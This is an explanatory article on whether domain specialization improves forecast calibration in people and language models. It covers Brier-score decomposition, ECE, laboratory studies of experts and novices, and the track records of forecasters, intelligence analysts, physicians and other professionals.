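# Does domain specialization make forecasters better calibrated, in humans and models

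## Calibration, discrimination and what counts as a specialist

A probability forecast is a numerical estimate of how likely an event is, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. Weather services, doctors, intelligence analysts and bookmakers have long made such forecasts, and language models (AI systems trained on very large amounts of text) now make them too. Domain specialization means concentrating on one field, as a cardiologist does, or as a developer does by training a model further on medical papers. Most people assume that specialists' probabilities are more trustworthy within their own field. Psychologists have tested that assumption for more than half a century, and whether it holds now matters to anyone choosing between a general AI model and one built for a single subject.

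Whether specialization improves forecasts depends partly on whether we want calibration or discrimination. Probabilities are calibrated if they match how often events happen in the long run, and they discriminate if they are higher for events that happen than for events that don't. A forecaster may be good at one and not the other.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between the probabilities a person gives to statements and how often those statements turn out true. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, illustrate it with all the occasions on which a person said 80%. The person is well calibrated at that level if 80% of those statements turned out true, overconfident if only 70% did, and underconfident if 95% did.

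A single miss is not evidence of poor calibration, since events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts, and more are needed than one might guess. Lichtenstein and her co-authors ran preliminary simulations of a person who says 20% where 35% would be right and 80% where 70% would be right. On a test of 100 questions, this person could look perfectly calibrated as often as half the time.

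Discrimination, which some papers call resolution, is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without it by always predicting the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind happen. If it rains on three days in ten in some town, a person who says 30% every morning will be perfectly calibrated, but the forecast won't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella that day. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) states the general result that the base-rate forecast has perfect calibration and zero discrimination.

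(The vocabulary is not uniform. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, use "discrimination" for how far apart people place phrases like "almost certain" and "almost impossible", which is a different thing and involves no outcomes.)

### The Brier score and its parts

The usual grade for probability forecasts is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average of (p − o)² over all the forecasts, where p is the forecast probability, between 0 and 1, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 when the event happens and 0.49 when it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens (Levy 2025, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*). Some papers add up the squares over every possible outcome, which doubles the score on yes-or-no questions, so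 scores from different papers may not be on the same scale.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has a 30% chance, reporting 30% gives an expected score of 0.21, reporting 50% gives 0.25, and reporting 0% gives 0.30 (lower is better). Counting right and wrong calls doesn't have this property. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) imagine an event with a true probability of 60%, where one forecaster says 60% and another says 100%. Both predict the event will happen, so they are right equally often, but their expected Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.40.

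In 1973 Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into three terms:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Computing miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty starts with grouping forecasts that have the same stated probability. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between a group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall base rate, so it grows as the forecaster sorts events into groups with more distinct outcomes. Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, and the forecaster has no influence on it. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, describe it as the inherent difficulty of the problem. They also note that Murphy's calculation is exact only when forecasters use a limited set of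 values. With probabilities like 0.3127, every forecast is its own group, and statisticians have to estimate the terms.

Because of the uncertainty term, comparing raw scores across subjects can be misleading. The best possible forecast that a fair die will land on six is one in six, which scores about 0.14 on average. Always saying 5% about events that happen 5% of the time scores under 0.05 and takes no skill. So a specialist in rare events can look much better than a generalist who answers questions close to even odds, when only the questions differ.

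### A worked example

Suppose that 30 of 100 events happen. A generalist who knows only the base rate forecasts 30% every time. A specialist knows enough to sort the events into two groups of 50, one with a true rate of 50% (25 happen) and one with a true rate of 10% (5 happen). The specialist's score depends on the probabilities they assign to the two groups.

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
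|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist, 30% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Specialist, 50% and 10% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Specialist, 80% and 0% | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

The specialist who says 80% and 0% sorts the events exactly as well as the one who says 50% and 10%, but scores worse than a generalist who knows less. A less overconfident specialist who says 70% and 0% would score 0.195, which still beats the generalist. The specialist falls behind once miscalibration adds more than 0.04 to the score, because the extra knowledge lowers it by only 0.04.

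The specialist's overconfidence is also easier to fix than the generalist's problem. Recalibration means fitting a correction to past forecasts and their outcomes, then applying it to the probabilities a forecaster gives. Here it would change 80% to 50% and 0% to 10%, lowering the specialist's score to 0.17. No correction can do this for the generalist, whose forecasts are all the same number. So if the record of past forecasts is long enough, poor calibration is a much weaker reason to reject a specialist than poor discrimination.

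### Expected calibration error

Machine-learning researchers often report calibration on its own, as the expected calibration error (ECE). *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) describes the usual method, which sorts predictions into bins of equal width (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), finds the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share that proved correct, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. In the example above, the generalist and the well-calibrated specialist both have an ECE of 0. The overconfident specialist is off by 30 points on one pile and 10 on the other, which gives an ECE of 0.20. ECE is not quite the same as Murphy's calibration term, though Yang and colleagues treat it as such. ECE averages the absolute gaps and Murphy's term averages their squares, so the same forecasts score 0.05 on Murphy's term.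 Neither measure shows whether the errors are towards overconfidence or underconfidence.

ECE depends on how the forecasts are binned. When Dimitriadis and his co-authors plotted one summer's rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 bins, the three plots differed drastically. The problem is worse for language models because they repeat a few confidence values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 mostly gave confidences of 90, 95 or 100 on a standard multiple-choice exam, and that its ECE shifted by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that ECE estimates are statistically biased and that researchers rarely justify their choice of bins. Small differences in ECE between two models therefore probably mean very little.

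Forecasts with a low ECE can still be poor. Resin reran a published comparison of ways to recalibrate image classifiers, which assign pictures to categories. On a ten-category dataset, the method with the lowest calibration error cut that error from 0.063 to 0.009 (in hundredths of a Brier point). But it also more than doubled the Brier score and raised the share of mislabeled pictures from about 5% to 11%.

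Something similar happens with real events. Yang and colleagues compared language models with the prices on a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. Across 1,367 events that ended before mid-October 2025, the model Llama-4-Scout was better calibrated than the market (ECE of 0.060 against 0.069) but had a clearly worse Brier score (0.219 against 0.187), so choosing between them on calibration alone would have meant picking the forecaster with the worse Brier score.

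### Three things people call specialization

"Specialist" can mean someone who knows a subject, someone who has practiced forecasting, or someone who answers only one kind of question. These traits often occur together, so it's easy to credit one with the effects of another.

An epidemiologist has subject knowledge but may never have put a probability on anything. The "superforecasters" that Mellers and colleagues studied are close to the opposite. They were the top 2% each year in a series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, and their backgrounds ranged from pharmacy to photography. None was a subject expert, because the questions covered too many topics for anyone to master, but they had skill and practice at forecasting itself. A racetrack bookmaker has the advantage of a narrow range of questions, setting odds on horses every day and learning the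 results by evening. Meteorologists have subject knowledge, forecasting practice and a narrow range of questions, so their excellent calibration can't show which of these matters.

Lichtenstein and colleagues credit Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy with separating "substantive" goodness, the knowledge of the topic that a probability contains, from "normative" goodness, which covers obeying the rules of probability and reporting what one really believes. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for AI. Their information gap is the distance between the probability supported by all the available evidence and the probability supported by the evidence the model has found. Their reporting gap is the distance between that second probability and the one the model gives. These gaps don't correspond exactly to discrimination and calibration. A specialist who could sort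 the 100 events but said 30% for all of them, out of caution, would be perfectly calibrated and have a reporting gap of 0.04, the whole value of the knowledge.

For a language model, the three senses correspond to different things a developer can do. Subject knowledge comes from fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples. The examples may be a field's texts, such as medical papers, or its outcomes, such as past cases with their results. Training on texts is not equivalent to training on outcomes, because a model can train on many papers without anyone grading its forecasts. Practice at forecasting comes from training on questions about many kinds of events, with rewards set by a scoring rule. Ye and colleagues did this with 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket, and Levy did it with much smaller models.

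A forecasting system wraps one or more models in software that searches for evidence, combines several forecasts and adjusts the result. The model may be a general-purpose one, used as released, that receives subject knowledge only when a question arrives. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, a search program gathered news and market prices for each event and gave every model the same material. It seems clearest to reserve "specialist" for a person or model with knowledge or training concentrated on one subject, and to count a system built on a general-purpose model as a generalist that can look things up.

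A narrow range of questions is the easiest of the three to miss, because the test itself may cover only that range. Yang and colleagues set out to measure forecasting across open domains, but 76% of their events were about sports. They report that the patterns held when they rebalanced the mix. Without that check, a reader could easily mistake skill at forecasting sports for general forecasting skill.

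### Why specialists might do better, or worse

One argument for specialists is that they use information better. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, review evidence that experts notice the cues that matter and see how they fit together, while novices attend to surface features. They suspect that people can learn general skills, such as framing a problem well and looking for evidence against their own view, but won't know how much weight each cue deserves without knowledge of the field. In the worked example, a forecaster needs that knowledge to sort the events into two piles.

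Specialists may also get better feedback, but this depends on the field. Weather forecasters learn within a day whether it rained, and when they gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. A clinical psychologist may never find out for certain whether a diagnosis was right, and political forecasters wait a long time for results that people can interpret in several ways. Larrick and Feiler argue that expertise requires quick, clear feedback and a predictable task. Where both are missing, long experience may mostly make specialists more confident.

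Larrick and Feiler write that "better accuracy rarely comes with better calibration". They cite a 2008 experiment in which Craig McKenzie and colleagues asked information-technology professionals and students questions about the industry, and had them give ranges they were 90% sure contained the right answers. The professionals' estimates were closer to the truth, but their ranges were also narrower. Both groups' ranges contained the true value less than half the time, and the professionals were about as overconfident as the students.

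Specialists can also neglect base rates. Mellers and colleagues used a standard problem in which 1% of women in a screening group have breast cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. A woman who tests positive has about an 8% chance of having cancer, because there are so many healthy women that false positives far outnumber true ones. People who forget the 1% give much higher answers. Mellers and colleagues cite earlier studies that found this error among doctors, nurses and even statisticians. In their own survey, 40% of superforecasters came within a point of the right answer, compared with 18% of ordinary tournament forecasters and 11% of undergraduates. This fits the idea that practice at forecasting teaches people to use base rates, though people who already use them may also be more likely to reach the top of tournaments.

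These expectations are compatible because they concern different terms of the Brier score. Knowledge of a field could improve discrimination while overconfidence worsens calibration, so the total score could improve or worsen.

### Compared with whom?

Studies also disagree because they compare specialists with different baselines. Three research teams could study the overconfident specialist from the worked example, reach different conclusions, and all be correct. The specialist has a better Brier score than a novice who says 50% to everything (0.22 against 0.25), but the two tie on ECE at 0.20. The specialist's Brier score is worse than the 0.21 that comes from always forecasting the base rate.

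Each comparison also answers a different question. Testing the same people inside and outside their field, as Lichtenstein and colleagues did with psychology graduate students, holds intelligence and habits with numbers fixed. It shows whether being in their own field helps, but not whether they are good forecasters. Comparing professionals with novices, as in the information-technology experiment, also includes the effects of age, training and every other difference between the groups. Comparing subject specialists with practiced generalists tests one kind of specialization against another, and is probably the most useful of these for someone deciding whom to ask. Simple statistics, such as a base rate or a formula with a few weighted factors, are often the hardest to beat. Mellers and colleagues note that human predictions have done worse than simple linear models in many fields.

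Results can also depend on how researchers choose their specialists. Larrick and Feiler define expertise as knowledge that leads to superior, reproducible performance, so experts do better than others by definition. Choosing specialists by job title or reputation doesn't guarantee that they do better. The choice of task can also determine the result. Larrick and Feiler observe that a financial analyst can be expert at valuing a company but have no edge in predicting changes in its share price, because the price already reflects what analysts know.

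Researchers can test the effect of specialization more cleanly in language models than in people, who can't be copied before they train. A developer can fine-tune a copy of a model on a single field and ask both versions the same questions, so that only the added training differs.

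## Laboratory tests of experts and novices

Psychologists usually test experts and novices with two-choice questions, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami has more residents. Participants pick an answer and state the probability that it is right, from 50% (a guess) to 100% (certainty). Overconfidence is the average stated probability minus the share of right answers.

The uncertainty term of the Brier score depends on the weather in a rain forecast, but in a quiz it depends on how many answers the participant gets right, because the event being forecast is that the participant's own answer is right. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest reading the term as a measure of knowledge. It is 0.23 for someone who gets 64% right and 0.09 for someone who gets 90% right. Experts can therefore score much better than novices without being better calibrated or better at discrimination, which in a quiz means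 being more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

### The hard-easy effect

In 1977, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff published *Do those who know more also know more about how much they know?* According to *Probability Judgment Accuracy*, their participants were on average 72.4% sure of their answers to general-knowledge questions and got 63.8% right.

People were most overconfident on the hardest tests and underconfident on the easiest, and their confidence roughly matched their accuracy on tests where they got around 80% correct. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff attributed this pattern, called the hard-easy effect, to people adjusting their confidence too little when the difficulty changes. For example, someone who is about 75% sure on every test will be overconfident on a test where they get 60% right and underconfident on one where they get 90% right.

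People who know more are better calibrated up to a point, because knowledge makes questions easier and brings their accuracy closer to their usual confidence. When Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave psychology graduate students questions on psychology and on general knowledge, the students were no better calibrated in their own subject. It is hard to compare experts with novices on the same quiz because the quiz is easier for the experts, who will usually look less overconfident even if they are no better at judging what they know.

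### How much of the effect is an artefact

Some of the hard-easy effect comes from the way researchers sort questions. Suppose every question on a test is equally hard, and people have a 70% chance of answering each one correctly and always state 70% confidence. They are perfectly calibrated. But some questions will get fewer right answers by luck. A researcher who sorts the questions by these results might find 60% correct in the "hard" group and 80% in the "easy" group, with confidence at 70% in both, which looks like a hard-easy effect. The 1977 experiments sorted questions by participants' own results, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff later acknowledged that this inflates the effect.

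A test with many trick questions will also make almost anyone look overconfident. Lichtenstein and colleagues give the example of asking whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. The scale limits which errors are possible too, because a person who gets everything right can't be overconfident, and one who gets half right can't be underconfident if the lowest confidence they can state is 50%.

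Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, removed the sorting problem by defining difficulty before anyone answered. They used 500 questions about which of two cities or countries had more people, which city was farther away, and which historical event came first. They called a question easy if one of the two numbers it compared was much larger than the other.

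They tested 12 untrained people, 15 people who had practiced with feedback in earlier experiments, and eight experts who had studied probability judgment, including themselves. (So these were experts in judging probabilities, with no special knowledge of geography or history.)

| Group | Share right | Overconfidence, in points | Murphy's miscalibration | Sensitivity to difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
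| Untrained | 68% | +6 | 0.012 | 0.37 |
| Trained | 67% | −3 | 0.006 | 0.30 |
| Experts | 75% | −7 | 0.010 | 0.60 |

Sensitivity is the rise in confidence from hard to easy questions, divided by the rise in accuracy. A perfectly sensitive person would score 1. A person who scores 0.37 becomes only about 7 percentage points more confident when their accuracy rises by 20 percentage points.

The hard-easy effect persisted under the better design. Ten of the 12 untrained people were underconfident on the easy questions, although the group was overconfident overall. The experts responded more to difficulty than the other groups did, but all eight were underconfident overall because they had overcorrected for the overconfidence they had read about.

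The remaining dispute is mostly about interpretation. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff point out that the effect can be seen as regression. If confidence follows difficulty less closely than accuracy does, it will stay too near the middle, too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. This explanation doesn't require any special bias towards overconfidence. But under either interpretation, anyone relying on the probabilities will still get overconfident answers to hard questions.

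The effect also makes it hard to say who is better calibrated. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated that the untrained group would be best calibrated on a test where they got 78% of the questions right, the trained group on one where they got 63% right, and the experts on one where they got 58% right. The trained group may have been better calibrated only because the test was about as hard as the ones they had practiced on.

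For the same reason, recalibration is more complicated than in the worked example in the previous section. A correction fitted on hard questions lowers a person's confidence, which may already be too low on easy questions. The psychologist Jon Baron, quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), thinks that no mathematical fix for overconfident ranges "will work consistently", but that some psychological methods might help a lot. Baron also says he doesn't know this literature well.

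### Ranges given by experts and novices

When a question has a numerical answer, researchers ask for a range. The hit rate is the share of ranges that contain the true value, so a calibrated person giving 90% ranges would have a hit rate of 90%.

McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, ran the comparison of information-technology professionals and students mentioned earlier. They gave 40 questions to 43 professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego. Half the questions were about the industry and half about the university. Each group was expert on one half and novice on the other, so differences in age or education between the groups mostly cancel out.

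Half of the questions asked for percentages, such as the share of students who came from San Diego. On these, the experts' ranges contained the true value 44% of the time and the novices' 41%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But the experts' ranges were narrower, and their midpoints were closer to the true value.

For example, suppose an expert and a novice each give 90% ranges for the prices of four houses, and every house sells for $500,000.

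| House | Novice's range ($ thousands) | Contains 500? | Expert's range ($ thousands) | Contains 500? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 425–725 | Yes | 475–575 | Yes |
| B | 275–575 | Yes | 425–525 | Yes |
| C | 575–875 | No | 525–625 | No |
| D | 125–425 | No | 375–475 | No |

The midpoints of the novice's ranges miss by $150,000 on average and the expert's by $50,000. But the expert's ranges are also a third as wide, so both have a hit rate of 50%. The expert is still far more useful, because the expert's ranges would have to be $150,000 wide to cover all four prices, and the novice's $450,000.

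On questions that asked for quantities, such as IBM's revenue, experts did have a higher hit rate than novices, 43% against 36%, and the difference was statistically significant. Their midpoints were again closer to the true values, but their ranges were no narrower. McKenzie and his co-authors suspect that the students couldn't make their ranges wide enough for the industry questions, where the true values averaged over 27 billion. They treat this result as an exception, which may be right, but it covers half of their questions. It seems fairer to say that expertise brought little or no improvement in calibration.

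The earlier studies they review also have mixed results. Önkal and colleagues (2003) asked professionals and well-informed amateurs to forecast exchange rates. Both groups' 90% ranges contained the actual rate between 40% and 56% of the time, and the professionals' ranges were no narrower. Auditors did much better in a 1982 study, where their 98% ranges for account balances contained the actual balance 93% of the time. But the researchers had trained them in giving probabilities and tested no novices, so auditing experience may not be the reason.

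In a second experiment, McKenzie and his co-authors described the percentage questions to 136 other students and asked them to predict the results. These students correctly expected experts to give narrower ranges with midpoints closer to the truth. But they predicted hit rates of about 75% for experts and 48% for novices, and the actual rates were 44% and 41%. One reason they overestimated the experts may be that people can see immediately how narrow a range is, but it can take a long time to find out whether it contained the right answer.

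### Confidence in wrong answers

*Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, a newer study by Yuhan Han and David Dunning, compared experts and nonexperts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident and were more confident when they were right. According to a summary by the Templeton Foundation, they looked less overconfident because they got more answers right, as we would expect from the hard-easy effect. This explanation weakens the apparent contrast with the study of ranges, which was less favorable to expertise.

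The experts' discrimination was about as low as the nonexperts', and the experts were at least as confident in their wrong answers. So in these fields an expert's answer is more likely to be right than a nonexpert's, but the expert's confidence doesn't help much in identifying wrong answers.

### Bridge players

In bridge, two pairs of players bid for a contract, a promise to win a certain number of rounds, and then play the cards. In *Facing uncertainty in the game of bridge* (1987), Gideon Keren asked expert and amateur players how likely the final contract was to succeed. The experts were almost perfectly calibrated and the amateurs were overconfident. Mellers and colleagues describe professional bridge players, like meteorologists, as well calibrated in their own field.

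One likely reason for the bridge result is that the experts were making a judgment they make in every game. Players who bid have to judge whether a contract will succeed, and they find out within minutes. McKenzie and his co-authors, by contrast, tested students who knew a lot about their university but had probably never needed to estimate what share of its students came from San Diego. The bridge result may therefore reflect practice with one kind of probability more than knowledge in general. Selection could also explain it, since players who misjudge contracts lose and perhaps never become experts.

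### Betting on one's own judgment

People seem more willing to act on their probability estimates in fields they feel they know. Heath and Tversky (1991) call this the competence hypothesis in *Preference and Belief*. When two bets have the same judged chance of winning, people prefer the one in a field where they feel competent.

In Heath and Tversky's fourth experiment, 23 students rated themselves strong in football and weak in politics, or the other way round. They predicted the winners of 20 football games and of 20 states in the 1988 US presidential election, and gave a probability for each prediction. Their pay depended on a Brier score, so they had a reason to be honest. Heath and Tversky then built sets of three bets with equal stated chances: one on a prediction in the student's strong field, one on a prediction in the weak field, and one on a draw of numbered chips from a box.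 If a student had said 70% for both predictions, the draw also had a 70% chance of winning.

The students ranked the bet in their strong field first more than half the time, even though over all the sets it would have won 60% of the time, compared with 64% for the bet in their weak field and 69% for the draw. They were overconfident in both fields, and more so in the one they knew better.

This seems to be the opposite of what Han and Dunning found, but the comparisons differ. In a quiz, experts score better partly because they are right more often. Heath and Tversky removed that advantage by matching the bets on stated probability, so their comparison tests only whether a 70% from a knowledgeable person is as reliable as a 70% from someone else. Their participants were also a small group of students who had rated their own expertise, and knowing a lot about football may not help much in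 picking winners.

Heath and Tversky think the preference comes from credit and blame. Someone who knows football can take credit for a correct prediction and call a wrong one an upset, while someone who knows nothing about it gets little credit for being right and looks ignorant when wrong. In another experiment, people paid an average of $7.12 for bets on familiar facts and $5.96 for bets on unfamiliar ones, though both were worth $7.50 on average.

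Later work supports the effect but complicates the explanation. In *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance*, Fox and Tversky (1995) found that people avoid bets with vague odds when they can compare them with clearer ones, but this dislike seems to disappear when they judge a vague bet alone. Don Moore and co-authors (2010) ran three experiments that separated vagueness from competence and found that each had its own effect. A person's willingness to bet on a prediction is therefore weak evidence that the prediction is good.

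### Known answers and future events

Apart from the bridge contracts, the exchange rates and Heath and Tversky's games and elections, these tests used questions whose answers somebody already knew. An expert can be certain of a quiz answer because they have read it. When the outcome is still unknown, as with next year's election, even the best forecaster may be unable to justify a probability far from the base rate.

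People also treat questions about the future differently from questions about the past. Heath and Tversky describe a 1970 experiment in which people guessed the result of a die roll either before the roll or afterward, while the result was still hidden. The chance of being right was the same, but those who guessed beforehand were more confident and bet more money. When Heath and Tversky offered 184 people a bet on whether a random stock would rise or fall tomorrow, or on whether it had risen or fallen yesterday, 67% chose tomorrow. So we can't assume that calibration in a quiz will carry over to forecasts. Quizzes also give no practice at revising a probability as news comes in, the part of forecasting that takes longest.

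## Track records of working professionals

Some specialists forecast events in their own field for a living, and their records avoid the main weakness of quizzes. But their questions depend on the job, so we can't fairly compare a meteorologist's Brier score with a lawyer's. Calibration is easier to compare, and it varies greatly between professions whose members all know their subject.

### Rain forecasts

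The US National Weather Service has included probabilities in its public rain forecasts nationwide since 1965. A forecast of 30% means a 30% chance of measurable rain at any one point in the forecast area during the stated period, as Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) explain in *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts*.

Meteorologists weren't always well calibrated. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a 1951 study in which eight professionals in Salt Lake City made 1,095 forecasts, and their probabilities were too high over most of the scale. They may have been hedging, because people complain less about carrying an umbrella on a dry day than about getting wet without one. In a 1962 study of 4,138 forecasts, the probabilities were too extreme at both ends.

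The forecasts that the Weather Bureau collected nationwide in 1967–68 were better calibrated than those in earlier studies. The published calibration curves each cover more than 16,800 forecasts. On average, the stated probabilities were off by 3 percentage points for the nearest forecast period and 5 for the most distant. Allan Murphy thought that forecasters had improved because they had gained experience with probabilities, and that some earlier studies looked worse because they were experiments or covered events that forecasters didn't usually put probabilities on.

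This is evidence that practice at giving probabilities matters separately from subject knowledge, since the forecasters of 1951 were professional meteorologists too. It isn't conclusive, because forecasting methods may also have improved over those years. An experiment from the 1970s supports the same conclusion, though it involved only two forecasters. They predicted the next day's most likely high temperature and gave the probability that the actual high would fall within a narrow band around it. Their probabilities were too high across the whole range they used.

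Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from everyday forecasts and experiments that weather forecasters can give reliable probabilities. According to Bickel, Floehr and Kim's *Comparing NWS POP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Murphy and Winkler also found in 1977 that the Weather Service had a skill score of about 31%, meaning its Brier score was about 31% lower than the score from always giving the base rate.

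Bickel and his co-authors checked 7 million rain forecasts for 753 places in the United States, made between November 2008 and October 2009. One day ahead, the Weather Service's forecasts of 10%, 20% and 90% were well calibrated, but when it forecast a chance between 40% and 80%, rain came more often than forecast. Four days ahead, its average forecast was 9.7%, but it rained 22.8% of the time. Some of this gap may come from the website, which didn't display a 0% chance or, in most regions, a 10% chance, because the researchers counted every blank as zero. With around 250,000 forecasts for each number of days ahead, even a small gap fails a test of calibration.

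The Weather Channel, a private broadcaster, deliberately avoided forecasts of 50% because it believed viewers would take them to mean that it didn't know. Bickel and his colleagues say this policy significantly degraded its forecasts. Expertise also stops helping when forecasts reach too far ahead. At eight days, The Weather Channel and a second private provider, CustomWeather, both scored worse than forecasting the base rate would have.

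### Intelligence analysts

Intelligence analysts are much harder to score than meteorologists because they seldom use numbers. An exception was the Middle East and Africa division of a Canadian government intelligence unit. Its analysts gave each forecast a probability from 0/10 to 10/10 in internal versions of their reports, then removed the numbers before the reports went out.

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 of these forecasts, which 15 analysts made between 2005 and 2011. A typical forecast was that two countries were very unlikely (1 out of 10) to launch an offensive war in the next six months. Outside experts on the subject judged what had happened. In the terms of Murphy's formula, the results were:

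0.016 (miscalibration) − 0.182 (discrimination) + 0.240 (uncertainty) = 0.074 (Brier score)

Always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.240, so the analysts' discrimination was about three-quarters of the maximum possible. 94% of their forecasts were on the right side of 50%.

The analysts erred mostly towards underconfidence. They were more underconfident on questions that the coders rated as harder, the opposite of the usual hard-easy effect, and on questions that mattered more to policy makers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that this came from a professional habit of caution. They also point out that the analysts rarely gave probabilities between 40% and 60%, whereas people who only wanted to play safe would have used that range often.

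Mandel and Barnes found that experience improved discrimination, the ability to tell events that will happen from those that won't, but made no difference to underconfidence. The chance that an event that happened had received a higher probability than one that didn't was 95% for senior analysts and 91% for junior ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Senior analysts usually had more than four years in the unit, although two of them count in both groups because they started the study as juniors.

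Because the analysts were consistently too cautious, recalibration worked well. Mandel and Barnes replaced each probability f with

t = f^a / (f^a + (1 − f)^a)

where a value of a above 1 makes forecasts more extreme. They found that 2.2 worked best, which turns 75% into about 92%, and 90% into about 99%. This cut the miscalibration term from 0.016 to 0.0018, which would lower the Brier score to about 0.060. But they chose 2.2 using the same forecasts that they then corrected, so the gain on new forecasts would probably be smaller. They advise other agencies not to copy the correction without studying their own record.

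The main doubt about these results is that they leave out many forecasts. About a fifth of the forecasts with numbers had no clear outcome, and 16% of all unconditional forecasts used words like "could" that the unit thought too vague for a number. The Brier score was still good, though it rose to 0.090 when Mandel and Barnes added back the forecasts with unclear outcomes, giving partial credit, and to 0.097 when they counted the vague forecasts as 50%.

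Another doubt is that the questions may have been easy. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up by the same team, examined 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 used verbal probabilities that the researchers could translate into numbers. Calibration was again very good, with some underconfidence, and the researchers found no support for easy topics as the explanation. Forecasts in the reports' key judgments were as accurate as the others. These results don't show that analysts' reports forecast better than other methods. Researchers still dispute, for example, whether a prediction market for US intelligence staff is more accurate, a question that Mandel (2019) considers unsettled in *Too soon to tell*.

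### Physicians

Pneumonia is the standard example of poor calibration among physicians. *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009, a reprint of their 1981 study) found that physicians at an outpatient clinic overestimated the probability of pneumonia in patients with suspected cases. An Overcoming Bias blog post, *Overconfidence Erases Doc Advantage*, cites one study in which doctors were on average 88% confident that a group of patients had pneumonia, but only 20% of those patients had it.

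The physicians were terribly calibrated, but their judgments could still be useful. If, say, 3% of all the patients had pneumonia, a group in which 20% had it would be at nearly seven times the usual risk. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead found that the physicians responded sensibly to how much the presence or absence of each symptom changed the odds. The physicians also seemed to use base rates correctly. Correcting an estimate of 88% to 20% would keep the useful part of their judgment.

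Physicians could have learned this correction from their own patients, but mostly they didn't find out which ones had pneumonia. In *Feedback and the Illusion of Validity in a Medical Clinic*, Bushyhead and Christensen-Szalanski (1981) show that physicians relied on chest X-rays to diagnose pneumonia but didn't order them for every patient who had it. If a physician X-rays only coughing patients who have a fever, every case of pneumonia the physician confirms will involve a fever, and the cases without one will be missed. Even long experience will then seem to confirm that fever is essential. Physicians in the clinic preferred the signs that went with pneumonia among the patients they X-rayed, although other signs predicted it better among all patients.

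More recent evidence comes from written scenarios. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021) reports a survey of practitioners at outpatient clinics in eight US states, of whom 585 responded. They estimated the probability of disease in four common situations, before and after a test. AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says*, a report in the radiology trade press, gives some of the figures for attending physicians, who have finished their training:

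| Situation | Attending physicians' estimate | Estimate from published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia after a positive X-ray | 95% | 46–65% |
| Pneumonia after a negative X-ray | 50% | 10–19% |
| Breast cancer after a positive mammogram | 50% | 3–9% |

The mammogram answer looks like the base-rate error from the standard breast cancer problem. It's unclear why physicians neglect base rates on paper when they seemed to use them in the clinic. Perhaps seeing many patients teaches them which diseases are common, but not how to combine that knowledge with a stated test result.

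Attending physicians, who had the most training, gave estimates somewhat closer to the evidence than residents (doctors still in training) or nurse practitioners did. This counts against the blog post's suggestion that overconfidence cancels out whatever physicians gain from knowing more medicine than nurses. The post's evidence was a study in which physicians' and nurses' patients used health services about equally, but service use doesn't show how accurately either group estimates probabilities.

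### Lawyers, finance chiefs and security officials

Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues (2010) asked 481 US lawyers with cases set for trial to name the minimum result that would satisfy them and the probability of achieving it. Compared with the eventual outcomes, the lawyers' estimates were overconfident, and 44% of the lawyers fell short of their own minimum. Lawyers with more years of practice were no better calibrated. Asking some of them to think of reasons they might fail didn't improve their calibration either.

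Finance chiefs did even worse at giving ranges. Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey (2013) collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns from senior finance executives over ten years. The executives were 80% sure that their ranges would contain the actual return, but only 36% of the ranges did. Executives who were overconfident about the market were also overconfident about their own companies' prospects.

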